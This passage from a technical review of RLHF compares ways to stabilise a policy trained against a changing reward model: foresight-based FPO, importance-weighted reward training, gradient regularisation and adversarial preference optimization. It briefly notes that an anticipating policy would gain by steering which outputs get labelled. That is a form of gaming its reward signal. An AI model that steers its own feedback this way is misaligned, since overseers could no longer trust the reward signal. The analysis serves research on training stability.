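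Zheng and colleagues' explanation for the small effect on SAC may be relevant to RLHF. In a one-parameter example, the actor's true reward is −θ²/5 and the critic's estimate is wθ. Ordinary gradient steps circle the solution many times before converging, while an anticipating actor takes a much more direct path. When they added SAC's entropy term, which rewards varied behaviour, ordinary learning also took a direct path. A KL penalty similarly discourages a policy from concentrating on a few outputs, so RLHF may already have some of this stability.

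Reduced cycling would then matter less for a reward model than one might expect from the large improvement in DDPG. Foresight could also still help by moving a policy away from a stable but poor resting point, but the control experiments do not isolate that benefit.

Zheng and colleagues prove only that learning converges to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium when it starts nearby, the gradient estimates are unbiased, and the leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's. In practice, they add a constant to the critic's curvature, and a large enough constant makes the leader learn like an ordinary learner.

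Critics and reward models also differ in how the policy affects their loss. The formula for the actor's effect on the critic's loss has two parts. The actor changes how often each action enters the loss, and it changes the returns that the critic has to predict, since the return from an early action depends on what the actor does later. In single-response RLHF with stable raters, only the first effect remains, because the label for an answer does not depend on the policy's other answers. DDPG and SAC train on stored experience, whose distribution their objectives treat as fixed, so their actors influence the critic only through the second effect, by changing its targets. Results with these algorithms are therefore indirect evidence about a policy that influences a reward model by choosing what people label.

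### Remedies without foresight

Several methods address the mismatch between a changing policy and its reward model without predicting the next update. In their controlled test, Gauthier and colleagues got the clearest results from two of these methods, a larger reward model and the full history of labels. They applied both to standard training, so it remains unclear how much FPO would add to a reward model that already fits well.

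In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues proposed another remedy, importance-weighted reward training. It gives an old label more weight if the current policy produces similar outputs more often than the earlier policy did. Suppose answer A made up 5 per cent of the old data and answer B made up the rest, but the current policy produces each half the time. Each old label for A then gets a weight of 10, and each old label for B gets about 0.53. In the earlier example, where A and B share one score and have labels 1 and 0, the weighted fit raises that score from 0.05 to 0.5 without any new labels.

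This weighting keeps the reward model relevant to what the policy now produces, but the policy still influences it. The shared score still equals A's current share, so an anticipating policy would still gain by producing A. The weights also make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 old labels provide about as much information as 190 labels from the current policy. No weighting can supply labels for outputs the earlier policy never produced.

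Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and a different group of colleagues studied in 2026, penalises steep gradients during policy training. Gauthier and colleagues explain that such methods assume a fixed reward model and rely on bounds that link a flatter objective to greater accuracy. They contrast this with FPO's correction, which can be a bonus as well as a penalty.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows a possible limit of a simple penalty on the squared length of the policy's gradient. A naive policy settled at y ≈ 4.99, where true worth was only half its maximum. The gradient is zero there, so the penalty is also at its minimum and would not move the policy away. The penalty could still help earlier in training by changing where the policy settles.

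Cai and colleagues let the reward model adapt more actively. Their method, adversarial preference optimization (APO), trains a policy and a reward model against each other so that the preference signal keeps up with the policy's changing outputs. Like other adversarial games, this co-training can be unstable. Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO only against standard iterative RLHF, so their experiments do not show how it compares with APO, importance weighting or gradient regularisation.
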